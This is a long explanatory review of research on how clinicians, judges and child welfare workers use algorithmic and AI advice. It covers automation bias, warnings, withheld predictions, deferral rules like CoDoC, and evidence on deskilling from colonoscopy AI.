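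Across all the questions, however, participants picked the right ingredient 57 percent of the time with forcing and 56 percent without it. Since forcing helped so much when the AI was wrong, it must have done some harm when the AI was right. By a rough calculation from these averages, forcing lowered accuracy after correct advice from about 72 to 67 percent. Forcing would therefore help more with a less accurate AI and could reduce overall accuracy with a more accurate one.

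Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, and people tended to catch more of the AI's errors with the versions they liked less. The delay would also be a drawback in a clinic, where a doctor who waited 30 seconds for advice on each of 40 patients a day would lose 20 minutes.

A warning that appears only when advice is doubtful should burden users less. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested such a warning with 72 physicians. All had completed training in AI, but in the same group's earlier trial, such training had not been enough to protect physicians from wrong advice. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors.

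Half of the physicians also saw a traffic light for each recommendation and ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100 percent, and green at 100 percent.

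Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is one of the more encouraging results on automation bias because the warning depended on the case, so it could in principle reduce trust in wrong advice without reducing trust in right advice. But the published summary gives only an overall score, so it doesn't show whether physicians with the cues also rejected more right advice. The trial also can't separate the effects of the light and the accuracy figure.

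The benefit would probably be smaller in practice. If the whole gain came from the three flawed recommendations, the cues raised scores on those cases by about 15 points. With a tool that is wrong in 10 percent of cases, the same effect would raise the average score by only about 1.5 points.

Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other models to detect. GPT-5.1 could detect a mistake that a researcher had inserted, but it might assign high confidence to a mistake of its own, and the other two models might make the same mistake. A better test would use recommendations that the AI itself got wrong.

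### Withholding doubtful advice

If software can detect advice that is probably wrong, it could hide that advice instead of adding a warning. Researchers call this selective prediction. They have usually evaluated it in simulations that assume a clinician who receives no advice will decide as if there were no AI.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians. The clinicians treated written cases drawn from real patients with respiratory failure, each of whom could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these. They decided three cases alone and then six with an AI that gave a separate prediction for each condition. For about half of the clinicians, the software replaced the wrong predictions with a message that the model deferred to the clinician.

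The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. To imitate an imperfect system, they also withheld some correct predictions, which made up about 11 percent of those withheld. The table covers only the conditions for which the AI's prediction was marked as potentially harmful.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
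| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed about as many needed treatments as when they saw the harmful predictions, and significantly more than when they worked without AI. This is a serious problem if a missed treatment does more harm than an unneeded one, as Jabbour and colleagues suggest may be true of respiratory failure.

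When the AI gave no prediction for a condition, clinicians may have assumed the patient didn't have it, even though they had to confirm beforehand that a missing prediction didn't mean that. Or the predictions they could see for other conditions may have distracted them. In an earlier experiment on wildlife conservation, people saw either all of the AI's output or none, and deferral did reduce the harm from inaccurate AI. Part of the problem may therefore be showing incomplete advice.

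Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool at work and by 2 points among those who had. This suggests that practice might help, but the experienced group also included more physicians and more older clinicians. The cases without AI also always came first, so clinicians may have missed more treatments later partly because they were tired.

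A hospital would have a harder task than the researchers because it wouldn't know the true diagnoses. It would have to withhold the predictions the AI was least certain about, and many of those could be right.

### Sending each case to the AI or to a clinician

Selective prediction leaves every decision to the clinician. With deferral, the AI decides some cases by itself and clinicians decide the rest. Nobody then has to judge whether to trust the AI in a particular case, but the rule that divides the cases has to be good.

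Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, developed such a rule, called CoDoC, at Google. It works with an existing AI that gives each image a score for how likely disease is. For a set of past patients, CoDoC needs the AI's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis. It uses these to estimate whether clinicians or the AI do better at each score:

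> clinicians' advantage = λ × (extra share of sick patients they would identify) + (1 − λ) × (extra share of healthy patients they would clear)

The extra patients are those with the score in question, counted as a share of all sick or all healthy patients. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much finding disease matters compared with avoiding false alarms. CoDoC sends the case to clinicians if their advantage is above zero and otherwise uses the AI's answer.

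Suppose a hospital has records of 200 women with breast cancer and 10,000 without it, and sets λ at 0.5. The AI would clear every woman in both groups below.

| | Scores just under the AI's cutoff | Very low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 10 | 2 |
| Cancers radiologists would find | 6 | 1 |
| Women without cancer | 500 | 6,000 |
| False alarms by radiologists | 25 | 240 |
| Radiologists' advantage | +1.4 points | −0.95 points |

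In the first group, radiologists would find 3 percent of all the cancers and wrongly recall 0.25 percent of all the healthy women, so CoDoC sends these cases to them. In the second group, they would find 0.5 percent of the cancers but wrongly recall 2.4 percent of the healthy women, so the AI decides and misses a cancer that radiologists would have found. A hospital that found this unacceptable could raise λ above about 0.83, and CoDoC would then send the second group to radiologists too.

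Past records contain few patients with the disease, so the estimate for any single score would be unreliable. CoDoC therefore smooths its estimates across similar scores. Dvijotham and colleagues prove that, if the estimates are right, no other rule based on the AI's score can do better.

The researchers tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 British women. Standard care, in which two radiologists read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements, had a sensitivity of 67.6 percent and a specificity of 96.1 percent. The AI alone had 64.9 and 93.9 percent. CoDoC reached 68.3 and 96.9 percent, or about 8 fewer false alarms than standard care for every 1,000 women without cancer. It would also have cut radiologists' work by about two-thirds. Combining the AI and radiologists this way gave better results than using either alone, and nobody had to weigh the AI's advice.

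For tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5 to 15 percent with three of five commercial AI systems. With the other two, no rule based on the AI's score could have achieved a significant improvement. Deferral helps only when the score indicates where clinicians are more likely than the AI to be right.

These results assume that radiologists would read a deferred case as they did originally. The selective prediction experiment gives some reason to doubt that, since clinicians decided differently when they knew the AI had withheld its prediction. Radiologists would also see a different mix of cases, with the easiest ones removed. Google DeepMind (2023) describes the setting for CoDoC as hypothetical.

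### Feedback about who was right

People could also learn for themselves when to trust an AI if they found out afterward whether they or the AI had been right. Explanations might then become more useful. For instance, a radiologist might discover that the AI is usually wrong when its heatmap highlights a rib.

The reanalysis by Berger and colleagues supports this idea, though only by comparing different studies. When people received explanations, studies that also gave them feedback found more synergy than studies that didn't. Feedback made no detectable difference when people received no explanations. Only 24 results came from conditions that combined explanations and feedback, so the estimate depends on very few experiments.

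The typical study also gave people little chance to learn, with one session, a median of 30 cases and no practice. In the three studies for which Berger and colleagues had data on individual decisions, participants gradually learned to side with a more accurate AI, but only when they had informative signals to learn from.

Even immediate feedback can fail. It did in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, where a patient's recovery was a poor guide to whether the AI's label was right. Telling a radiologist the biopsy result should work better, since it shows directly whether a diagnosis was right.

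But hospitals mainly biopsy patients whom somebody already suspects of having cancer. If a radiologist rejects the AI's warning and sends the patient home, the radiologist may not find out for years, if ever, whether the patient had cancer. Radiologists who rely on this feedback would therefore learn more about their false alarms than about the cancers they missed. A hospital could partly correct this by having a second radiologist review a random sample of rejected warnings.

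### What has worked with real patients?

None of the experiments in this section affected a patient's care. The evidence on order, explanations, forcing functions, traffic lights and withheld advice comes from written cases, images or simple tasks, and the evidence on CoDoC comes from old records.

The best evidence from real care supports using AI to divide up the work, as in the Swedish breast screening trial. But at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show that it is safe to let the AI clear some women alone, as CoDoC would.

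The evidence for feedback is weaker. At the Kenyan clinics, coaching and comparisons with colleagues may have helped reduce unresolved red alerts, but this feedback was about how clinicians responded to alerts, not whether the alerts were right.

Older tools that made clinicians record a reason for not following the advice improved care more than other tools did, though the requirement may not have been the cause. This requirement is meant to make advice harder to reject, while a cognitive forcing function is meant to make it harder to accept. Before choosing either design, a hospital should therefore know how often its tool is right when clinicians disagree with it.

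## Does working with AI advice weaken clinicians' own skills?

Clinicians need their own skill to catch an AI's mistakes, and they keep that skill partly by working without help. If relying on the AI weakens that skill, they become worse at checking the AI. In the earlier example of 100 cases, the AI was right in 80 and only the doctor was right in another 10, so the doctor could add at most 10 right answers. If lost skill cut those 10 cases to 5, the doctor could add at most 5.

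*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how a better tool can make this problem worse. In the model, an organization pays for its staff to practice finding errors, but practice seems less worthwhile when an automatic checker already finds most of them. With a mediocre checker, the organization catches 86.8 percent of errors while the checker works and 75.0 percent when it first fails. With an excellent one, the organization catches 99.3 percent while the checker works but only 21.5 percent when it first fails, because the organization has stopped paying for routine practice. These numbers follow from the model's assumptions and don't describe a real workplace.

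*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with distinguishing three harms. Deskilling means losing a skill one once had. Never-skilling means that a trainee never develops a skill because the AI does the work that would have taught it. Mis-skilling means learning the AI's mistakes, as when physicians in experiments by Vinas and colleagues came to believe the AI's meaningless labels. *AI as Teammate* (2026) argues that deskilling is the easiest of the three to notice and reverse, since the clinician's earlier performance provides a comparison and the remedy is to resume practice. But people can also learn from a tool, so working with AI could make them more skilled.

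### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling in medicine comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In late 2021, four Polish centers introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The AI was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

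Before they began using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterward, on days without AI, they did so in 22.4 percent of 648 patients, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times as high as before (interval 0.53 to 0.89). Doctors with higher detection rates prevent more cancers.

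Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off.

### Was it really a loss of skill?

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop in detection. The patients were slightly younger afterward, which should lower detection, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. But the researchers didn't know why 37 percent of the patients were having a colonoscopy, so they couldn't fully account for differences in risk.

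The number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argued in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that tiredness or lack of time could explain the lower detection rate, a problem Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge. Poland had suspended its screening program in January 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists. But the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less than the number of those procedures did.

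Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they had changed their habits instead. To rule out other trends, Budzyń and colleagues similarly argue that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in so short a time. That argument also counts against a true loss of skill, and fits better with doctors paying less attention on days without AI, which may be easier to reverse.

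*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that detection of advanced adenomas did not fall. Doctors found 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after. But these growths are so rare that the interval includes both a fall and a rise of nearly half.

The detection rate also fell much more among the five female doctors, from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, than among the 14 male doctors, from 25.2 to 22.4 percent. By a rough calculation, the five women account for about two-thirds of the drop in detections, although they did only about a quarter of the colonoscopies. Part of the result could therefore be explained by a few doctors having an unusually good three months before the AI arrived.

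Replying to letters about the study, Budzyń and two co-authors say they designed it to generate hypotheses and that trials are now needed to show whether the effect is real.

### Weighing the gain with AI against the loss without it

Randomized trials have usually found that AI raises adenoma detection while it is in use. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled gain of 8.1 percentage points across 20 trials. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one trial in which the adenoma detection rate rose from 40.4 to 54.8 percent and another in which it rose from 20.3 to 29.1 percent. But the extra adenomas in the first trial were mostly small, and neither trial measured whether patients got fewer cancers. Some trials have found no clear gain. In *Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice*, experienced doctors found adenomas in 44 percent of patients with AI and 43 percent without it.

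If both the gain and the loss are real, the overall effect depends on how often doctors use the tool:

> overall change = (share of colonoscopies with AI × gain with AI) − (share without AI × loss without AI)

If doctors' adenoma detection rate rises by 8.1 percentage points when they use AI and falls by 6.0 points when they work without it, they would find adenomas in more patients overall as long as they used AI in at least 43 percent of colonoscopies.

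That calculation may be too favorable to AI. After the Polish centers introduced AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients when they used it and 22.4 percent when they didn't. A trial that started then would have shown a gain of 2.9 points, even though both rates were below the 28.4 percent found before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues therefore suspect that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors' unaided detection had already fallen. But a change in patients or workload could also have lowered both rates, and the difference between 25.3 and 28.4 percent could be due to chance.

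### What happens when the AI is taken away?

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found a growth of at least 5 millimeters.

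| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better while they had AI. After adjustment, neither group's detection rate changed significantly from before AI to after it, so the trial found neither deskilling nor learning.

This is reassuring but doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the interval allows for a fall to about 23 percent, which would be nearly as large as the fall in Poland. They also gained nothing from the AI while it was on, so they may not have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors were still improving with practice, which could have hidden a loss.

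Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. They suggest that AI may weaken unaided performance only temporarily. However, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues found no decline at a Japanese hospital where doctors worked both with and without AI for three years. Their study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, compared 4,712 matched patients. In colonoscopies without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates improved, and those who had started with low rates stayed about the same.

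The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomed this result but noted that it came from one hospital and that the research team included developers of the AI. The doctors may also have improved over the three years for other reasons.

### Do trainees learn from AI?

Trainees could be at greater risk because they have less skill, and inexperienced clinicians are more likely to follow wrong advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* warns that people who train in ultrasound only with AI may never learn to tell when it is wrong. It also says there is no direct evidence of deskilling among sonographers.

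Studies of medical trainees have mostly found that they learn from working with AI rather than lose skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI and three who had learned without it. After training, each doctor did their first 1,000 colonoscopies without AI. Those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5 percent of patients, and the others in 30.3 percent. The AI-trained doctors also spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, perhaps because the AI's frequent alerts had taught them to look carefully. The study included only six doctors, so one or two naturally careful people could account for the difference.

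Randomized studies have had similar results. In *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) taught 24 trainees and junior radiologists to recognize cleft lip and palate on ultrasound. Each week for four weeks, participants studied 20 cases, with or without AI, and then took an exam of 300 cases. Those who studied with AI did better in later exams. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, surgical trainees practiced stitching a kidney wound while AI showed them the path an expert would take. They still performed better than other trainees when they worked without this guidance.

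Outside medicine, the results are more worrying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomized trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading. People who had briefly used AI did worse and gave up more often when working without it than people who hadn't used it. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a trial by Anthropic with 52 software engineers. Those who had an AI assistant scored 50 percent on a later quiz about the task, and the others scored 67 percent. But *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), another randomized experiment, found no such harm, and people with less education did slightly better afterward if they had used AI.

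The way people use the AI may explain some of these differences. A trainee who sees a box around a growth still has to recognize it and can learn what to look for next time, but someone who copies a finished answer can skip that step. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a supporting experiment in high-school mathematics, in which students with unrestricted AI did worse afterward without it, while those with an AI tutor designed to guide them largely avoided this harm. The medical studies used AI for teaching, often for only a few weeks, so they don't show what happens to a doctor who has AI for every patient throughout years of training.

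### The parallel with pilots

Aviation researchers have studied this problem for longer. Gan and Gan describe simulator research in which pilots who relied on automation retained their ability to control the aircraft better than they retained the thinking skills needed for manual flying. Among 126 airline pilots, recent practice predicted performance on a manual landing approach more strongly than total flying experience did. If the same is true of doctors, decades of experience may not protect skills they have stopped using.

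US airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days. This rule guarantees some practice, but not necessarily in flying manually. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often, but a government audit three years later found that the agency lacked a good way to determine how often they did.

### Has anyone tested a remedy?

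Yuichi Mori, who co-authored both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there was no established solution to deskilling. The most common proposal is regular practice without AI. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off. But the Polish doctors were already doing nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI. If their decline was real, working without AI on some days was not enough to prevent it. Practice may also need to include feedback on what the doctor missed.

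Deciding before seeing the advice would make clinicians use their own judgment in every case. Researchers have tested how this order affects accuracy, but those tests don't show whether it preserves skill over months or years. Deciding first would also be awkward in colonoscopy, where the AI marks growths as they appear, because the doctor would have to inspect the bowel twice.

Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately. This is sensible because results with AI can hide a loss of skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people scored higher on logic puzzles with AI than they did later without it.

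However, monitoring individual doctors this way would be slow. By a standard calculation, a hospital would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies from each doctor before and 800 after to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 28 to 22 percent. The Polish doctors averaged about 40 each in each period. A hospital could get an answer sooner by testing doctors on recorded colonoscopies in which it already knows where the growths are.

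### Does a lost skill matter if the tool is always there?

Working with AI advice doesn't always weaken clinicians' skills. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade says he used to worry that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. About 15 to 20 years later, surgeons could deal with many of those complications without opening it.

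Rare AI failures, such as those caused by a cyberattack, may not justify much unaided practice. Suppose the AI is unavailable for 1 percent of 10,000 colonoscopies. With the same gain and loss as before, doctors would find adenomas in about 6 fewer patients while it was off and about 800 more while it was on. Practice is easier to justify for emergencies, where a patient could die within minutes if the clinician can't manage without the tool.

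Losing a skill can also do harm while the AI is working, because somebody has to find what it misses. In the same exchange of letters, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov warn that doctors may start looking for the AI's marks rather than for growths. A doctor who has stopped searching will miss anything the AI doesn't mark. This matters less as the AI misses fewer growths, but then there is also less reason to have a doctor check its work.

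## What happens when judges and child welfare workers get algorithmic advice?

Risk scores reached American courts long before AI reached most clinics. Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*. Researchers can therefore study thousands of real decisions, but the results are harder to evaluate than in medicine. If a judge jails someone before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court. People also disagree about what the decision should achieve, whereas a doctor and a patient usually both want the patient to recover. Courts and child welfare agencies have also long faced complaints of unequal treatment, so it matters whether officials use the advice in the same way for everyone.

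After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the person can go home until the trial, and may require them to deposit money with the court first (cash bail). A pretrial risk score estimates how likely the person is to miss a court date or commit a new offense if released. Dozens of US jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a simple formula based on the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026, *Triage Score*). It gives one score from 1 to 6 for missed court dates, another for new offenses, and a warning flag for violence. Each jurisdiction has its own rules for turning these into a recommendation, such as release without bail.

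### The outcomes nobody sees

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, tested a machine learning model on past bail decisions in New York City. Judges there decide by predicting whether a defendant would fail to appear in court (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024, *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*). The records can't directly show how many missed court dates the model would have prevented.

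Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss court. The model would have recommended jailing 10 of those 70, including five who missed court, and releasing 10 others whom the judge jailed. It predicts that only one of these others would miss court, which would lower the total from 14 to 10. But the judge may have jailed them for reasons that aren't in the records, such as a remark in court about leaving the state. If six of them would have missed court, the total would rise to 15. Nobody can check how many would have missed court, because the judge jailed all 10. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine which outcomes, or "labels", they can observe.

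Kleinberg and colleagues reduced the problem by comparing judges. New York assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 70. The researchers can have the model pick 10 of the lenient judge's 80 to jail, then compare missed court dates among the remaining 70 with those among the strict judge's 70. The outcomes are known because everyone in both groups was released.

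In one simulation, using the model reduced crime (here mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7 percent with no increase in the number of people jailed, or reduced the number jailed by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. No judge saw the model's predictions, so these figures don't show what judges would have done with its advice.

Later research also suggests that judges make avoidable errors. Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20 percent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes when they predict misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

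### What judges did with the advice

Virginia gave judges risk scores for felony sentencing, partly to reduce its prison population. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges responded by giving longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter sentences to people with lower scores. But the researchers detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. In a 2019 version of the study, they also found that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

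One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because young people seem less to blame. The accuracy formula used for medicine would count this leniency as wrongly rejected advice whenever the young person reoffended. But unlike a doctor who rejects a correct diagnosis, the judge may not have made a mistake, because the judge may have predicted the risk as well as the tool did and decided to accept it.

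Kentucky provides rare evidence of how a recommendation affects judges, separate from the prediction behind it. Judges there already had risk scores when, in June 2011, the state began recommending that they not require money bail from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Nothing changed for high-risk defendants, so *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared them with the low-risk and moderate-risk defendants before and after the change. The recommendation raised the share of lenient decisions by 10 to 15 percentage points, or about 50 percent, which implies that judges had previously been lenient in 20 to 30 percent of these cases.

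The judges had learned nothing new about defendants' risk, so better prediction can't explain the change. Albright suggests that the recommendation protected the judges' reputations, because the legislature that designed it would share the blame if a released defendant committed a violent crime. Clinicians could have the same incentive to follow an AI if they expect to be blamed more for an error after rejecting its advice than after following it.

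Even so, judges often went against the recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) reported that the release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants in Kentucky rose from 63 to 67 percent, whereas full adherence would have added 37 points. (This rise may be smaller than Albright's partly because a defendant asked for money can pay it and go home.)

### One risk score in two states

Researchers have since tested the PSA in randomized trials. In Dane County, Wisconsin, court officials saw it in a randomly chosen half of first hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The first analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), covered one judge.

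A trial like this avoids part of the selective labels problem because researchers can measure the difference in errors between the two groups of judges without knowing either group's total. Suppose judges without the score release 700 of 1,000 defendants, and police rearrest 140 of them. Judges with the score release 700 of another 1,000, and police rearrest 120. The judges with the score wrongly released 20 fewer people and rightly released 20 more (580 instead of 560). Because defendants were assigned at random, about the same number in each group would not have reoffended if released, so the judges with the score also wrongly held about 20 fewer.

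In *Does AI help humans make better decisions*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) applied this reasoning to 1,891 Dane County cases from the trial's interim data and found no significant change in the accuracy of decisions.

The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), reached a similar result. The advice changed decisions. Among defendants with a score of 5 for new offenses, 45 percent avoided cash bail when officials saw the PSA and 58 percent when they did not. But among all defendants, 28 percent had a new offense with the PSA and 27 percent without it. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly either.

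Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may have predicted risk poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. Bail may also have had little effect on behavior. The researchers estimate that cash bail would keep only about 5 percent of defendants from misbehaving. If so, even perfect predictions could have prevented little crime.

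The trial may also have underestimated the effect of the advice. The same officials decided cases with and without the PSA. Unlike in the Kenyan trial, what they learned from the advice could therefore have influenced their decisions in cases without it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how judges' reactions to advice can bias such estimates.

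Imai and colleagues report a larger trial of the PSA in four Utah counties, with 9,855 first arrests. Judges there made the first decision from written files, without a hearing. The table shows how often judges set cash bail in both trials, calculated from the published figures.

| | Dane County, without PSA | Dane County, with PSA | Utah, without PSA | Utah, with PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended release without bail | 15% | 11% | 80% | 72% |
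| PSA recommended something stricter | 43% | 52% | 85% | 84% |

As in most of the medical experiments, people shifted their decisions toward the advice but often went against it. If judges had always followed the PSA, they would have imposed cash bail more often in Dane County and far less often in Utah. Whether judges should follow it more closely therefore depends partly on how harsh they already are.

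Whether a judge decides better than an algorithm also depends on how bad each kind of error is. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the Dane County judge's decisions with those of the PSA alone and of Llama 3, an LLM given the same facts. Both would have required unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better than the PSA only if an unnecessary cash bail counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. Below that ratio, it was unclear which was better.

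In medicine, by contrast, the AI alone often beat the professional. But the PSA is a simple formula, and Llama 3 received only the facts the PSA uses, so their results are weak evidence about what a current model could do with a full case file.

In Utah, judges with the PSA set less cash bail, so their decisions look better the more harm one thinks cash bail does. Imai and colleagues also argue that a risk score is incomplete because it doesn't show how much bail would reduce the risk. Suppose two defendants each have a 40 percent chance of a new arrest if released without bail. Cash bail would cut the risk to 10 percent for one and leave it unchanged for the other. They have the same risk score, but bail helps prevent crime only in the first case. The researchers propose "triage scores" that would account for the outcomes of each possible decision, though they haven't yet built one for courts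 to use. Many medical alerts have the same limitation, because they estimate how ill a patient will become but not how much treatment would help.

### Which families should social workers visit?

Child welfare workers make a similar choice when somebody reports that a child may be in danger. They can't visit every family, and they often have only minutes to decide.

De-Arteaga and colleagues (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020) studied call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who used a tool that scored each report by risk. A technical fault had made the tool display some wrong scores, so the researchers could compare each displayed score with the correct one. Screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. In particular, they were more likely to order an investigation when the displayed score was too low.

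This is better evidence for human discretion than most of the medical experiments, because the errors were real and the screeners resisted many of them. But they could also hear the caller's account and look up the family's history, so they may have judged the danger from those sources without noticing anything wrong with the score.

The agency's investigations also became better targeted. After it adopted the tool, the share of investigated reports that led to services or involved a family with an open case rose from 37 to 44 percent. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes could explain the increase. It also has a selective labels problem, because nobody knows what investigators would have found in the homes they didn't visit.

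In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomized trial that dealt with both weaknesses. In a large Colorado county, teams of about five workers met on weekday mornings to decide which reports to investigate. For a randomly chosen group of families, the teams could also see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. The researchers followed 4,681 children through statewide hospital records, which exist whether or not anyone investigates the family.

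Children in the group with the tool did better. An index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 5 percent of the time). Injury-related visits fell by 21 percent, from about 166 to 132 per 1,000 children, but this result was less certain (p = 0.068).

These results are among the most encouraging for advisory AI in real decisions, but they are fragile. Grimon and Mills had chosen the six parts of the index in advance but not how to combine them. When they simply counted the relevant hospital visits, the improvement was only marginally significant (p = 0.100). They also found no significant change in repeat reports or foster care placements.

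Workers with the tool investigated no more families overall, and no more of those with high scores. They seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. The children they decided not to investigate later had fewer worrying hospital visits. Among those they did investigate, the agency found injuries in about 11 percent, compared with 6 percent without the tool. Meeting notes included family structure and recent changes more often when workers had the score. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, leaving them more time to consider the new report.

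The tool's designers had left the new report out of the model. Workers therefore had an important fact that they knew the score didn't include, as in Meehl's example of the professor with a broken leg. Most physicians in vignette studies don't have this advantage.

The trial couldn't test the algorithm alone, partly because state law requires an investigation of some allegations whatever the score, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. They made assumptions that favored the algorithm, and workers with the tool still did slightly better. Under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, however, the difference could be due to chance. The trial therefore suggests synergy but doesn't establish it.

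### Do officials use the same advice differently for different groups?

Albright found that lenient recommendations in Kentucky helped Black defendants less than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendations.

A gap like this can appear even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose two judges are each lenient with 30 percent of defendants. The first sees 90 white and 10 Black defendants, and the second sees 50 of each. A new recommendation leads the first judge to be lenient with 60 percent, while the second ignores it. Overall, leniency rises from 30 to 49 percent for white defendants but only from 30 to 35 percent for Black defendants.

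The Colorado results point the other way. Without the tool, Black children with below-average risk scores were about 60 percentage points more likely to face an investigation than other children with similar scores. With the tool, the two groups were investigated at about the same rate. A low score may have led workers to question their assumptions about a family. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

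An official could also follow advice when it fits a stereotype and ignore it when it doesn't. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, call this selective adherence. In a Dutch experiment with 904 members of the public, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert.

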